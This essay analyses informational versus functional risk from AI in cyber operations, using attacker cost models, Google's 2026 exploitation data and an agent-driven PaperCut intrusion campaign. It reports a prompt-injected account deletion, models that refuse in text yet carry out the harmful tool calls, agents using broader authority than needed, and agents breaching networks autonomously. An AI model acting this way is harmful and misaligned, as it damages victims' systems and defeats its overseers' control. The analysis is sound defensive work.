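# Functional and Informational Risk from AI in Cyber Operations

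## What do informational and functional risk mean in a cyber operation?

A hostile cyber operation is an attempt to enter, spy on or damage computer systems without their owners' consent. Criminals mount these operations for money, and states for intelligence or sabotage. An AI system can make them more dangerous in two ways. Informational risk arises when the system gives a person knowledge or text to use in an attack. Functional risk arises when the system itself finds weaknesses, breaks in and moves through a network. The distinction affects which safeguards might work, because developers designed many of them, especially training models to refuse harmful requests, for written answers.

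### How an intrusion works

An intruder usually needs a vulnerability, a flaw in software or its configuration that lets someone do what the owner did not permit. The *vulnerability* entry in the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's glossary lists more than a dozen official definitions, many of which also cover security procedures and internal controls. Under those definitions, a help desk that resets passwords for any caller is a vulnerability too. According to CERT/CC, a US centre that coordinates the disclosure of vulnerabilities, flaws can enter a system as early as its design and as late as its deployment, so a careless installation can leave well-written software open to attack.

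An exploit is code, or a sequence of actions, that uses a vulnerability. Its value to an attacker depends a good deal on timing. A zero-day is a vulnerability for which no fix exists when someone first uses it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it slightly differently, as a vulnerability unknown to the software's provider, who therefore has zero days to prepare. An n-day is a vulnerability that is public, or for which a fix (a patch) already exists, but which remains open on every machine where nobody has installed the fix. The patch window is the time between the release of the fix and its installation on a given machine. N-days give attackers more to work with than zero-days do, because both the announcement and the fix point to the weakness.

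Breaking in is only part of a cyber operation. Bengio and colleagues describe a "cyberattack chain" in which attackers look for targets and weaknesses (reconnaissance), develop and deploy the means of attack, maintain their access, and then pursue an objective such as stealing data or destroying systems. ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' behaviour that the US non-profit MITRE maintains, divides the process more finely, into fifteen stages, or "tactics". Older lists have fourteen because, as MITRE's *Updates* (2026) records, the April 2026 version split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment. Much of the list concerns what happens after the break-in, when the intruder steals passwords, learns the layout of the network, moves from the first compromised machine to others (lateral movement), and collects data and carries it out (exfiltration) or encrypts it for ransom. CyberDefenders'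 *MITRE ATT&CK*, a training site's guide, warns that no single intrusion uses every tactic and that attackers skip some tactics, return to earlier ones and repeat them. Someone has to decide what to try next after each result.

The same techniques can be lawful in penetration testing, where experts attack a system at its owner's request to find weaknesses before somebody else does. A tester may run the same scan, use the same exploit and make the same lateral movement as a criminal. The difference is the owner's permission, which may not be apparent from the commands.

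### What a language model does, and what an agent adds

A language model is a program that has learned patterns from a very large amount of text and generates new text in response to input. Developers train it by adjusting its numerical weights, first on general data and then, in post-training, on examples and feedback that shape how it answers and which requests it declines. On its own, a model only produces output and cannot open files or connect to servers. Bengio and colleagues therefore distinguish the model from the system around it. For example, GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, filters, web access and other software.

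An agent is a language model that uses tools in a loop, choosing each action after receiving the result of the last. A tool may be a calculator, a web browser, or a command line with network access. In outline, the surrounding software gives the model a goal and a description of the available tools. The model then produces a line in an agreed format that names a tool and its inputs. The software recognises the line, runs the tool and adds the result to the model's input, and the model produces the next line. This continues until the agent reaches the goal, gives up, or someone stops it.

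*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) lists four parts of an AI agent: the model, modules that take in information from the environment, modules that act on that environment, and a memory that persists from one step to the next. The agent framework is the software that supplies the tools, the memory and any division of work among several models. An operator can replace the model in a framework with another.

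The danger an AI agent poses depends on both its model and its tools. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 agent tools, says that the underlying model determines how prone an agent is to misbehave, and the tools determine whether that tendency can turn into harm. A model with excellent hacking skills but no tools can only produce text, while a mediocre one with a command line and an administrator's password can do real damage.

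### Two risks under several names

Informational risk is harm that occurs only if a person acts on what a model has written. Functional risk is harm that a system causes through its own actions on computers, such as scanning, exploiting and moving through a network.

The person in the definition of informational risk is whoever uses the text, not the victim. If a criminal asks a model to word a fraudulent email and then sends it, the risk is informational. If an agent writes the email, picks the recipients and sends it, the risk is functional, even though a recipient still has to fall for it.

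The labels "informational" and "functional" are not standard. Li and colleagues distinguish generation-time risks from action-time risks. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment*, distinguish content safety from action safety. Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, compare safety in text with safety in tool calls. Bengio and colleagues sort attacks mainly by how automated they are, from a model that helps with single tasks to a system that runs the whole operation.

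The vocabularies only partly overlap. An agent that scans a network while a human operator directs every step is "assisting" by the measure of automation, but it is acting on computers, so anything the scan breaks is functional harm. Bengio and colleagues also arrange their chapters differently, putting cyberattacks under malicious use and loss of control over AI systems under malfunctions. Functional risk can fall under either heading, because a server goes down in the same way whether or not anybody ordered the attack.

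The distinction between informational and functional risk is unusually sharp in cyber operations. Someone who learns from a model how to produce a pathogen must still buy materials and do laboratory work. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) contrasts this with cyberattacks, which can take place entirely in the digital domain and so, in theory, without any human involvement. It adds that cyberattacks lead to harm less directly, since the damage depends on what the attacker hits.

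### Information as a hazard

Informational risk has an older literature. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, defined an information hazard as a risk from the spread of true information that may cause harm or "enable some agent to cause harm". He divided these hazards by what one party conveys to another. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen or the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, or a demonstration that something is possible, which may be enough for a competent developer even without details. An attention hazard arises when someone points to one potent possibility among many that are already public.

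Bostrom's data, idea and attention hazards each have a counterpart in computer security. A working exploit is a data hazard. A remark that a certain kind of software tends to fail in a certain way is an idea hazard. A ranking of which published flaws are most worth an attacker's time is an attention hazard. Attention hazards weaken the common defence that chatbots only repeat what is already on the internet. Bostrom points out that an adversary has countless ways to do harm and must search among them. With so many flaws on public record, a pointer to the right one saves the attacker work even if every word of it is public. Only measurement can show how much uplift this gives, meaning how much more a person achieves with a model than with the other means available.

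Bostrom's concept only partly covers informational risk. He restricts it to true information, which excludes the lies in a fraudulent email, although such an email is a clear case of a model writing something that a person then misuses. He also treats harms that come from a machine's "agency" separately. He defines a robot hazard as one that derives mainly from a system's physical capabilities, and an artificial intelligence hazard as one that derives mainly from the sophistication of the program, whatever means of action it starts with. An agent that breaks into networks has elements of both, because it needs skill as well as means of action, though these are a command line and a network connection rather than wheels and arms. Fifteen years on, his broad separation between the dangers of spreading knowledge and the dangers of a machine's conduct still holds up well.

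### One flaw, four forms

Suppose a company sells a program that organisations use to exchange files over the internet. A flaw in the program lets an outsider read stored files without logging in. The company has announced the flaw and released a fix, but some customers have not installed it. A language model can be involved in this situation in four ways.

| What the model or system does | Who acts on the target | What stands between the output and damage | Does withholding the text prevent the harm? |
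|---|---|---|---|
| Explains the flaw | Nobody, until a person turns the explanation into an attack | Understanding, writing the exploit, finding an unpatched server, and all the later stages | Only if the person cannot learn the same thing elsewhere |
| Writes an exploit that nobody has run | Nobody yet | Someone's decision to run it, code that works, a server without the fix | Yes, if no equivalent is in circulation; after delivery nobody can recall it |
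| Writes an exploit that a person runs | The person | The target's defences, and the person's skill in whatever comes next | Yes, if the refusal comes before delivery and the person has no other source |
| Receives a goal, selects targets, acts and adjusts | The system | The target's defences, limits on the system's tools, and anyone able to stop it | No reader is waiting for the text; someone has to block the actions |

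The explanation is the easiest case to classify, though it may be the hardest to police. The company's announcement already describes the flaw, and an administrator deciding how urgently to install the fix will ask the same question as an attacker, possibly in the same words. An attacker who gets the answer still has most of the attack to carry out. A refusal therefore removes only the model's uplift, which may be large for a beginner and close to nothing for an expert.

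A finished exploit removes much of that work. The file does no damage while it sits on a disk, and a defender may want it to check whether the fix has worked. But the recipient can copy it and pass it on to someone who could not have written it.

When a person runs the exploit, that person still chooses the target and the timing, and has to decide what to do if it fails. Many people will take the error message back to the model. Someone who pastes each error into a chat window and runs whatever comes back is doing by hand what an agent framework does automatically. This is still informational risk, because every step passes through a person who could stop, but someone who does not understand the code is not much of a check.

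In the last case, the operator supplies only an aim, such as obtaining the files of organisations in a certain industry. The system looks for servers that run the program, finds out which ones lack the fix, breaks into those it can, and changes its approach when an attempt fails. It may never produce an explanation of the flaw that anyone reads. Li and colleagues point out that a chatbot's refusal to produce malware provides some real safety, but refusal provides much less in an agent that will not talk about malware yet runs a command that downloads and starts it.

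An operator can put a human in the loop, meaning that a person must approve or choose an action before the system carries it out. The risk is still functional, because the system's actions cause any damage that follows, but a person can again reject an action. An approver who clicks through a hundred requests an hour adds little protection.

### Where the harm lies

Li and Zhao offer a formal reason why withholding text prevents harm when a model is asked for an explanation but not when it is delegated an attack. If a is what a model does in response to a request and out(a) is the text it emits, then content harm, on their account, is a function of that text alone, written h_c(out(a)). Their examples include defamation, leaked secrets and instructions for wrongdoing, and they hold that the same piece of disinformation is equally harmful whoever asked for it. If that is right, a developer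 can collect outputs, label them as harmful or harmless, and train a model on those labels. Refusal then prevents the harm, because the harmful text is never written.

Action harm depends on two facts outside the text, authority and provenance. If auth(a) is the authority that an action a exercises and A is the authority that the user granted, the action is over-privileged when auth(a) ⊈ A, meaning that it uses some power the user did not grant. Provenance is whether the action carries out the user's wishes or an instruction that someone planted in a document or web page the agent retrieved, which is called prompt injection. Li and Zhao illustrate both with a command to delete user number 7731. The string contains nothing secret or offensive, but the command is harmful because the deletion goes beyond anything that a "QA demonstration", the pretext in the planted text, could license, and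 because the instruction did not come from the user.

They therefore argue that refusal is the wrong basic tool for a system that acts. A refusal leaves the user without help, while the safe course is usually to do the task with no more authority than it needs. Because refusal is all or nothing, it cannot allow a task while limiting its scope. In their scheme, refusal is the extreme case in which the permitted scope is empty.

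The usual way of scoring agents also ignores how much access they have. An evaluator gives a point when the model refuses a malicious request or complies with a harmless one. An agent with access to a single folder therefore gets the same score for completing a harmless task as an agent with access to the whole account. Li and Zhao would score three properties separately: competence C (the action accomplishes what the user intended), restraint R (auth(a) ⊆ A) and resistance B (the action does not obey adversarial control). An action counts as aligned only if all three hold, S* = C ∧ R ∧ B.

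Li and Zhao report that a base model with no special defences refused the account deletion, while a version trained to reject injected instructions carried it out in 78% of such attacks, because the request contained none of the wording it had been trained to treat as dangerous. Models with this kind of training failed at the first step on 47–77% of harmless agent tasks, compared with 3% for the base model. Frontier models without defence training kept to the least necessary authority throughout in under 15% of requests, often choosing a broader tool because it required fewer inputs. Li and Zhao conclude that safety of action has to come from least privilege, the old security principle of granting only the authority that a task needs, and that a separate monitor should enforce it. The monitor holds a record of A, checks each proposed action against it, and then permits the action, narrows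 it or passes it to a human.

These figures call for some caution because they all come from earlier studies by Li, Zhao and their collaborators, and the paper is a position paper that reads those studies in support of its thesis. Its boldest claim is that no training on inputs and outputs can install safe action in a model. Its own opening example casts doubt on this, because the base model refused the deletion, so something in its weights must have responded to the situation. Authority is not always absent from the input either, since an operator can write the limits into the instructions. These objections do not undermine the more modest claim that this section needs, which is that the string alone does not settle whether an action is harmful, and a refusal score does not measure whether an agent stayed within its limits.

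### Exploit code, the hard middle case

Exploit code also challenges the half of the account about content, because its harm depends on facts outside the text, as the harm of an action does. An administrator can run the code from the file-exchange example on her own server as a test, but a stranger who runs it there commits a crime. The code does nothing on a server with the fix, so it becomes less dangerous as more customers install the fix, even though the text stays the same. Still, the code is only text until someone runs it, and a model that declines to write it withholds something of real use.

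Bostrom's categories help to explain why an exploit can pose both informational and functional risk. It is a data hazard when a person receives it and an information system hazard when a computer does. Bostrom uses the second term for harmful effects of inputs on a machine's behaviour, and he includes worms and viruses in this class. An exploit can act on a computer directly, whereas an explanation has no effect until someone understands it.

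The definitions above can still be used to classify any particular case. If a person takes the exploit and runs it, the risk is informational; if an agent writes the identical file and runs it, the risk is functional. But the definitions don't settle whether a model should write exploits on request. A blanket refusal takes a tool from defenders, and Bengio and colleagues warn that overly broad restrictions of this sort can slow the spread of defensive technology, because attackers and defenders use the same methods. Lawyers face a version of this problem when they consider whether code is speech or a device, and Li and Zhao list the boundary between content and action among their open problems.

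### Whose permission counts?

Li and Zhao wrote their definition of over-privilege for an agent that works for an honest user and oversteps. The definition has to change to cover a deliberate attack. Suppose a criminal tells an agent to break into a hospital's network and gives it every permission he has to give. If the agent gets in, it has accomplished the user's intent, so C holds. It has also done nothing that he did not authorise, so auth(a) ⊆ A and R holds. The definition therefore does not classify the agent as over-privileged, even though it has carried out the attack.

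The third property, B, formally covers the case, since Li and Zhao count a malicious request as a form of adversarial control. But the request is malicious because the hospital did not agree to it, and neither A nor the instruction's provenance shows this. The instruction came from the real user through the proper channel.

We can fix this by letting A stand for the authority granted by the target's owner. For every machine m that an action touches, let A_m be the authority that m's owner has given to whoever is behind the action. The action is unauthorised if it exercises authority outside A_m on any of those machines. The user's own grant still matters as a second condition, since an agent that wipes its user's files without permission has also gone too far. This definition distinguishes a penetration tester from a criminal even when they issue identical commands, because only the tester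 has the owner's consent.

This version also fits one of the definitions of a vulnerability in NIST's glossary, a weakness that someone could exploit "to violate the system security policy". Such a weakness means that the machine permits an action its owner has not authorized, and an exploit is a way to take that action.

Li and Zhao's remedy relies on a monitor that compares an action with a recorded grant, which works only when the person who runs the monitor wants it to work. An attacker who operates his own agent framework will leave the monitor out or set it to allow everything. The target has its own access controls, but the exploit defeats those. The only other party that could check is the company that runs the model, if there is one, and it sees only the user's claim to have permission. Anyone can write that the hospital has hired them to test its network. So the repaired definition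 is right about what makes the action wrong, but the evidence of whether the action was authorized is in a contract that the model and its provider may never see.

It also judges steps one at a time. A hospital lets anyone read its public website, so an agent that does reconnaissance there has not exceeded its authorisation, even if it is preparing a break-in. Building an exploit against a copy of the software on one's own machine is also allowed. The operation becomes unauthorised when it first enters something the owner has closed off. Before that point, anything objectionable lies in the operation's purpose, which is hard to infer from single steps.

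### But is every action not also text?

Someone might object that the distinction between informational and functional risk is confused, because a language model produces only text. The command that deletes an account, the scan and the exploit all leave the model as strings of characters. If functional risk is text with software attached, a filter that catches dangerous text should be able to handle both kinds of risk.

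This is partly right. Each action passes through a written command, which a filter or monitor can inspect, and a command that the framework never carries out does no harm. The same weights also produce the prose and the commands.

J. L. Austin showed in *How to Do Things with Words* that some utterances are actions as well as descriptions. Bostrom relies on Austin to limit what counts as an information hazard. He excludes the case of a dictator who proclaims "Invade that country!", even though the proclamation spreads information that causes a great deal of harm. The order does harm because an army stands ready to carry it out. A tool call resembles the order because software will execute it, whereas an explanation goes to a person who may or may not act on it.

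A model's text and its tool calls can contradict each other. Cartagena and Teixeira found cases in all six models they tested in which the model refused a harmful request in its written answer but carried it out through tool calls, and 219 such cases remained when the models' instructions stressed safety. Anyone who read only the text would have recorded a refusal. A provider can also catch harmful text any time before someone uses it, but, as Li and colleagues note, nobody can "unfilter" a deleted file or a completed payment.

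Who or what receives the model's output also determines the type of risk when there is no agent in the usual sense. Bengio and colleagues mention experimental malware that contacts an AI service while it runs and obtains new code to get past antivirus software. The model has no tools, and to the provider the exchange may look like an ordinary request for code. But the malware runs the code without a person reading it, so the case falls under functional risk.

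## How does the threat change when the system carries out the attack?

A threat model describes who might attack whom, by what means and at what cost. Defenders need one because they can't protect everything equally. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, advises companies to specify which tools, skills and resources an attack requires, to consider attackers from novices to advanced state groups, and to find the steps at which attackers usually get stuck. AI help matters most at those steps, because making an easy step easier changes little.

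Most of the Forum's members decide whether a model needs extra safeguards against cyber misuse by asking whether it significantly helps people with little expertise to mount sophisticated attacks, and whether it can carry out an attack from start to finish without human intervention. The first question mostly concerns informational risk, since the help the Forum has in mind is specialised knowledge, troubleshooting and instructions. The second concerns functional risk and involves several variables besides the attacker's skill.

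### What automation changes

Someone who attacks with a chatbot's help still has to judge whether its answers are right. According to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, an analysis from the think tank CSIS, unskilled criminals often miss mistakes in AI-written code, and moderately skilled groups gain most from AI because they can check it. An agent does some of this checking itself by running the code against the target's server, reading the error and trying again. The operator still has to set up and direct an agent framework, but more people can probably do that than can write an exploit.

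Each target also takes less human labour. A human intruder spends hours on each network, reading the results and deciding what to try next, which limits how many networks a crew can attack. With an agent, most of the human work is preparation, which the operator can reuse for every target.

Speed matters at two points in an attack. The sooner an attacker has a working exploit for a newly announced flaw, the more machines still lack the fix. After the break-in, a human defender must intervene before the attacker controls the network, so an analyst who reads the alert after an hour is too late to stop an intrusion that takes ten minutes.

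Agents can also work on many targets at once. The Frontier Model Forum contrasts attacks that depend on an operator's expertise and availability with autonomous systems that could run continuously against several targets. These attempts are not independent, though, because agents using the same exploit will all fail against machines that have the fix.

Computer worms spread quickly and in parallel decades ago, without anyone at the keyboard, so these features are not unique to AI. But a conventional worm follows the rules its author wrote and stops where they stop working, while an agent can adjust after a failure. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026), a university security centre's account of a recovered session log, describes an agent that, after a single human prompt, concluded that it could not get into three servers and estimated that few others ran the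 same product. It then surveyed ten families of products for a flaw that would open more machines, but ordinary careful configuration stopped it.

The types of weakness that attackers exploit have hardly changed. In November 2026, Google and its incident-response arm Mandiant wrote of attackers who use agents that "the mechanics of the intrusions remain the same" (Help Net Security, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits with no human in*, 2026). The intruders still relied on stolen passwords and unpatched machines. CSIS cites figures from before the wave of agent attacks that show a similar pattern: 82% of the intrusions detected in 2025 involved no malware, and identity weaknesses, such as stolen logins, played a material part in almost 90% of the cases that the security company Palo Alto Networks investigated. An agent still cannot enter a machine that has no usable weakness.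 Google also found that current agent frameworks "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch.

### Which targets are worth attacking

Lower costs could matter even if agents are worse at hacking than people. An attack pays when p × v > c, where p is the chance of success, v is what a success is worth to the attacker, and c is the cost of an attempt. Only targets worth more than c/p are therefore worth attacking. All the figures in this table are invented.

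| | Human attempt | Agent attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of an attempt (c) | $5,000 | $20 |
| Chance of success (p) | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Target must be worth more than (c/p) | $100,000 | $1,000 |
| Attempts that $5,000 buys | 1 | 250 |
| Expected successes for $5,000 | 0.05 | 5 |

The agent succeeds in only 2 of every 100 attempts. Compared with the human attacker, the success rate falls by a factor of 2.5, but the cost falls by a factor of 250, so the threshold falls by a factor of 100. In this example, a small firm or school worth $5,000 to a criminal was safe from human attackers, whatever the state of its defences, because it wasn't worth their time. It loses that protection even though its own systems haven't changed. To restore the old threshold, defenders would have to reduce the agent's chance of success from 0.02 to 0.0002.

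This leaves out some costs, such as preparing the campaign. If preparation costs F and the attacker has N similar targets, the campaign is profitable only when N(pv − c) > F. With targets worth $2,000 each, the agent in the table earns an expected $20 per attempt, net of the attempt's cost, so an attacker who spends $10,000 on preparation needs more than 500 targets to make a profit. This favours attacks on widely used software, which offers many similar targets.

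Turning access into money also has a cost, because someone has to negotiate the ransom or find a buyer for the data, and then launder the proceeds. If this costs m for each success, the condition becomes p(v − m) > c, and the target must be worth more than m + c/p. With m at $3,000, the agent's threshold rises from $1,000 to $4,000, and making the break-in even cheaper would help the attacker very little. The calculation fits criminals better than spies, who may want one particular ministry's files almost regardless of cost.

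### The race against the patch

Suppose, again with invented figures, that the share of machines still unpatched t days after a fix is released is exp(−t/20). Half the machines are patched after about 14 days. An attacker whose exploit is ready after 30 days finds 22% of machines still unpatched. One whose exploit is ready after a day finds 95% unpatched, more than four times as many.

Most of that gain comes from cutting the preparation from 30 days to 4, which raises the open share from 22% to 82%. Going from 4 days to 1 adds 13 percentage points, and going from 1 day to four hours adds about 4 more. Once attackers can build exploits within a few days, defenders who patch at this pace have already lost most of the protection that patching gave them.

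The calculation assumes that the exploit works. Help Net Security, citing Google's findings, reports that hundreds of non-working exploits appeared online after official fixes for two flaws in the programming language PHP were released on 21 October 2026. Researchers still had to check each one.

A zero-day works against more machines than any n-day, because no machine has been patched yet, but somebody has to find the flaw first. If AI makes it quick to turn a patch into an exploit, attackers have less reason to look for zero-days. We should then expect exploitation of known flaws to rise faster than exploitation of unknown ones.

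### Google's count of exploited flaws

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026), published on 30 September, is the best available test of this prediction. According to Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026), the researchers examined disclosure and exploitation data from January 2025 to August 2026. They counted new entries in the public register of vulnerabilities (CVEs) and the flaws that attackers were seen exploiting, rated flaws on Google's own risk scale, and identified those that AI had probably discovered.

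Monthly vulnerability disclosures rose from 5,045 in January 2026 to 10,740 in August. Attackers exploited 141 flaws in those eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026) gives the monthly averages in the first two rows below. The third row is the difference between them, assuming the total includes the zero-days. The fourth row is Google's totals of 28 and 75 divided by the number of months.

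| Exploited flaws per month | 2025 | January–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| All | 10.5 | 18 |
| Zero-days | 8 | 11 |
| Known flaws (n-days) | 2.5 | 7 |
| Flaws that Google rates High Risk | 2.3 | 9.4 |

Exploited n-days more than doubled while zero-days rose by about a third, as we would expect from the calculation. Google's researchers also attribute most of the growth to n-days, but n-days made up only about three-fifths of the increase, so zero-days contributed a fair amount too.

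The rise in zero-days also depends heavily on August 2026, which had 22, according to Help Net Security's November report. If the average for the eight months was 11, the other seven months averaged about nine. That is close to the monthly averages for the previous three years. TechRadar's *Google reveals huge number of zero-days patched in 2025* (2026) gives totals of 100 for 2023, 78 for 2024 and 90 for 2025, or between six and a half and just over eight a month. The study's data end in August, which could be the start of a new trend or an unusually bad month.

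Steve Povolny, a researcher at the security company Exabeam, took the modest rise in zero-days to mean that AI models are good at uncovering known flaws but not yet mature enough to find important new ones widely. He thought it less likely that attackers are finding many zero-days unnoticed. Google suggests that attackers may find known flaws (n-days) easier or more efficient to exploit. This seems a better explanation than either, because attackers who can exploit known flaws don't need to find new ones.

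It is much harder to establish whether AI caused the increase. The study counts flaws but doesn't record which tools each attacker used, and Google describes attackers' use of language models to analyse patches only as "possible". Other causes could produce the same figures. Google points out that only about one disclosed flaw in 431 was exploited, so the monthly counts are small and can shift with vendors' disclosure schedules or a burst of activity by one group. The number of affected vendors also grew. In *Google*, a news report on the study, Greig (2026) names Oracle and the router-firmware company Totolink among a handful of vendors behind many of the disclosures.

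AI can also increase exploitation even if attackers don't use it. If defenders' AI tools find more flaws, vendors will publish more fixes, which gives attackers more n-days to choose from. Hacktron, an AI research agent, found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's remote-support software. Google saw one group exploit it within four days of disclosure, and five more groups within seven.

AI-found flaws may be especially attractive to attackers. Half of the AI-found flaws Google identified let an attacker run code on the target remotely, compared with 26% of other flaws. The researchers think this largely reflects where research programmes point their agents. They also warn that public data undercount AI discoveries, because the register has no standard label for them and cloud companies often fix such flaws without requesting an entry.

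Google's study is of limited use for the first calculation, about cheaper targets, because it counts flaws rather than victims. Each flaw counts once, whether an attacker uses it against a single bank or a thousand schools.

### PaperCut, August 2026

The PaperCut attacks show how many victims two software flaws can produce. Organisations use PaperCut NG and MF to manage printing. Two flaws in these programs, used together, let an outsider run code on the server without logging in. GreyNoise, which monitors scanning and attacks across the internet, investigated a campaign exploiting them in which AI agents did much of the work.

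- 27 August 2026: PaperCut Software warned that attackers were already breaking into customers' servers and told customers to restrict access immediately. Help Net Security's *Attackers plant remote access tools on compromised PaperCut servers* (2026) reports that the company later traced the break-ins to two zero-days.
- 28 August: The company released emergency patches, and a second, strengthened set later the same day.
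- Within a day: Researchers had working exploits that they had made with AI, according to the summary of Google's timeline in OKDiario's *La era de los ataques autónomos con IA ha llegado*.
- 31 August: The campaign's earliest recovered activity dates from this day. Blackpoint Cyber's *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts* describes files from the attacker's exposed server, including comparisons of patched and unpatched versions of the program. Google also places the mass attack four days after disclosure.
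- Under four hours after starting from an empty workspace: The attacker ran code on a real victim's server. Two hours later the attacker had domain administrator rights, which give control of an organisation's Windows network.
- Once the automated campaign was under way: GreyNoise recorded 11 compromised organisations in 26 seconds.
- 11 September: News reports carried GreyNoise's count of at least 440 compromised servers at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries.

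The flaws were zero-days when anyone used them before 27 August, but they were n-days by the time of the campaign that GreyNoise describes. The published accounts don't indicate that the agents discovered them. The attacker seems to have worked from the fixes. On the invented curve above, 82% of machines would still be vulnerable to an exploit that is ready after four days. Very little of those four days went into building the exploit.

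A human team might have started as quickly. The first group to exploit the BeyondTrust flaw also did so within four days, and Google credits AI only with discovering that flaw. The breadth of the PaperCut campaign is more unusual for what appears to be a single operator, but the agents may not account for all of it. Blackpoint recovered scanning and exploitation programs that handled many targets at once, classified failures and retried. The pace of eleven organisations in 26 seconds looks more like that of such a program than of a model choosing each step separately. If so, the AI contributed to the break-ins mainly by writing and adapting the tools quickly.

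According to Help Net Security's *AI agents exploited PaperCut flaws to breach 395 organizations* (2026), the agents ran on Codex, OpenAI's agent framework for programming, and used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek and publicly available hacking tools. The attacker built a private lab with a vulnerable copy of PaperCut to develop and test the exploits while compiling target lists.

The agents did less well after they got in. They collected passwords or other credentials from 280 victims and extracted system or domain secrets from 147, but gained domain administrator rights at only 12 organisations, about 3% of the total. Where they succeeded, they were fast, taking between five and 144 minutes. One American high school lost control of its network seven minutes after the break-in. A defender who relies on someone noticing an alert would have had little chance of stopping that attack.

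More than half of the victims, 204, were in education. GreyNoise attributes this to PaperCut's customer base, so it may not be an example of the shift towards less valuable targets in the first calculation. GreyNoise also could not tell whether the attacker meant to sell the access or use it for theft or ransom. Without knowing what the access was worth or what the campaign cost, we can't say that the campaign was profitable.

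Patching could not have protected everyone, either. The security company Huntress tracked about 2,500 PaperCut installations, and 47% ran versions so old that no patch existed for them by the end of August. Suppose that 47% of machines never receive the fix and the rest follow the invented curve. A one-day exploit then finds 97% of machines open and a 30-day exploit still finds 59%. Speed matters less in such a population, since even a slow attacker finds plenty of open machines, and the low cost of each attempt matters more. (Some of these owners could upgrade, and a server that nobody can reach from the internet is harder to attack, so 47% is a rough guide at best.)

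Automation also reduced the attacker's control. The operator, whom investigators believe to be Russian-speaking, had a list of 28 countries to avoid, most of them in the former Soviet region. GreyNoise still found victims in Russia, Kazakhstan, China and Pakistan, all of which were on the list. Threat models commonly use an attacker's motives to predict who is at risk, which works less well when the agents don't follow the attacker's instructions.

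### The sceptics

Before the events of August to November 2026, several analysts argued that AI had changed the threat less than people feared. They gave different arguments, and the events affect each one differently.

In their January 2025 position paper, *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk*, Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue that testing what a model can do does not measure risk, because risk also depends on how often attackers would use the capability and how much damage they would do with it. They expect attackers to adopt a tool if it lowers costs, lets them reach many more victims, requires less skill or gets past defences.

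Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing, the fraudulent emails that trick people into giving up passwords or money. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, could write such emails fluently, but the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in reported phishing in 2023. An industry group saw a gradual rise until March 2023 and then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of Freenom, a provider of free internet domain names. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what limited phishing, so that, in terms of the first calculation, AI had cut a cost that was already small. They acknowledge that criminals may instead have been slow to adopt the technology.

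They also tested chat assistants on 100 realistic questions that an attacker might ask, and found that the models usually complied but were only moderately accurate. They judged this use a moderate risk. That judgment concerns informational risk, so attacks by agents do not refute it. Their account of low adoption is now out of date, at least for the exploitation of software flaws. But the PaperCut campaign supports their framework, because its most striking feature was the number of victims, and they expected the ability to attack many victims to be one of the advantages that would drive adoption. The campaign provides no new evidence about phishing.

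The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) summarises a roundtable of more than fifty experts held on 17 July 2025, so its findings were already six months old when it appeared in January 2026. Participants broadly agreed that attackers' adoption of AI had been "incremental, not transformative", because phishing, stolen credentials and known vulnerabilities still made money. One participant said that rational actors would not build new tools while the old ones worked.

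This argument is outdated in one respect, because it assumes that attackers would have to build the tools. The PaperCut operator combined an existing framework, an existing model and public hacking software. The observation that attackers rely on known vulnerabilities still holds, since the campaign exploited flaws that already had fixes. So does the participants' caveat that the unreliability of agents on long tasks "should not be mistaken for safety", since even short periods of autonomy might speed up an attack. The PaperCut operation, for example, reached its first victim in under four hours.

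Several participants also predicted that AI would help defenders find and fix flaws so quickly that attackers would turn from exploiting code to deceiving people. Google's figures show no sign of attackers abandoning software flaws by August 2026. However, the figures don't cover deception, and the participants didn't say when this would happen.

CSIS published its analysis after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model with advanced hacking abilities, on 7 April 2026. CSIS acknowledges that CrowdStrike, a security company, found an 89% increase in attacks by adversaries who use AI between 2024 and 2025, but argues that most of those attacks used existing methods. It concludes that AI made attackers more efficient rather than more innovative, and that autonomous attacks were "largely aspirational", with human operators still central.

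The description "aspirational" was outdated by the end of the year. The PaperCut campaign came in August, and in November Google reported a framework called exploit_agent that compared code before and after a fix, wrote an exploit and launched it without human intervention. However, NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* points out that Google gave no number of victims and did not establish that the framework's exploits produced the stolen data on the same server.

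CSIS's claim about efficiency has held up, and Google said much the same in November when it remarked that the mechanics were unchanged. CSIS was also right, as far as anyone can tell, that AI was not yet supplying attackers with zero-days at scale. In *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses*, Google announced its first case of an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop, but one case is far from scale. The 22 zero-days of August might change this assessment, but nobody has shown that AI found them.

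CSIS calls faster, cheaper and more accessible attacks the urgent problem, and says policymakers should for now worry about those rather than about an autonomous agent with a zero-day. The first calculation supports that priority. CSIS describes the shift as "a change in timelines, not in type", which is true of the techniques, but the range of victims can change as well. In the calculation, an agent that uses no new technique and succeeds less often than a human makes it worthwhile to attack targets with a hundredth of the value previously needed. If real costs fall even a tenth as far, many organisations that were too small to interest a human attacker will become worth attacking.

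CSIS's view that mid-level attackers gain most also seems right so far. The PaperCut operator set up a test network, assembled the tools and recorded the project's progress, which suggests at least moderate skill. The campaign is therefore weak evidence that a novice could do the same.

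## What can current models do in controlled tests?

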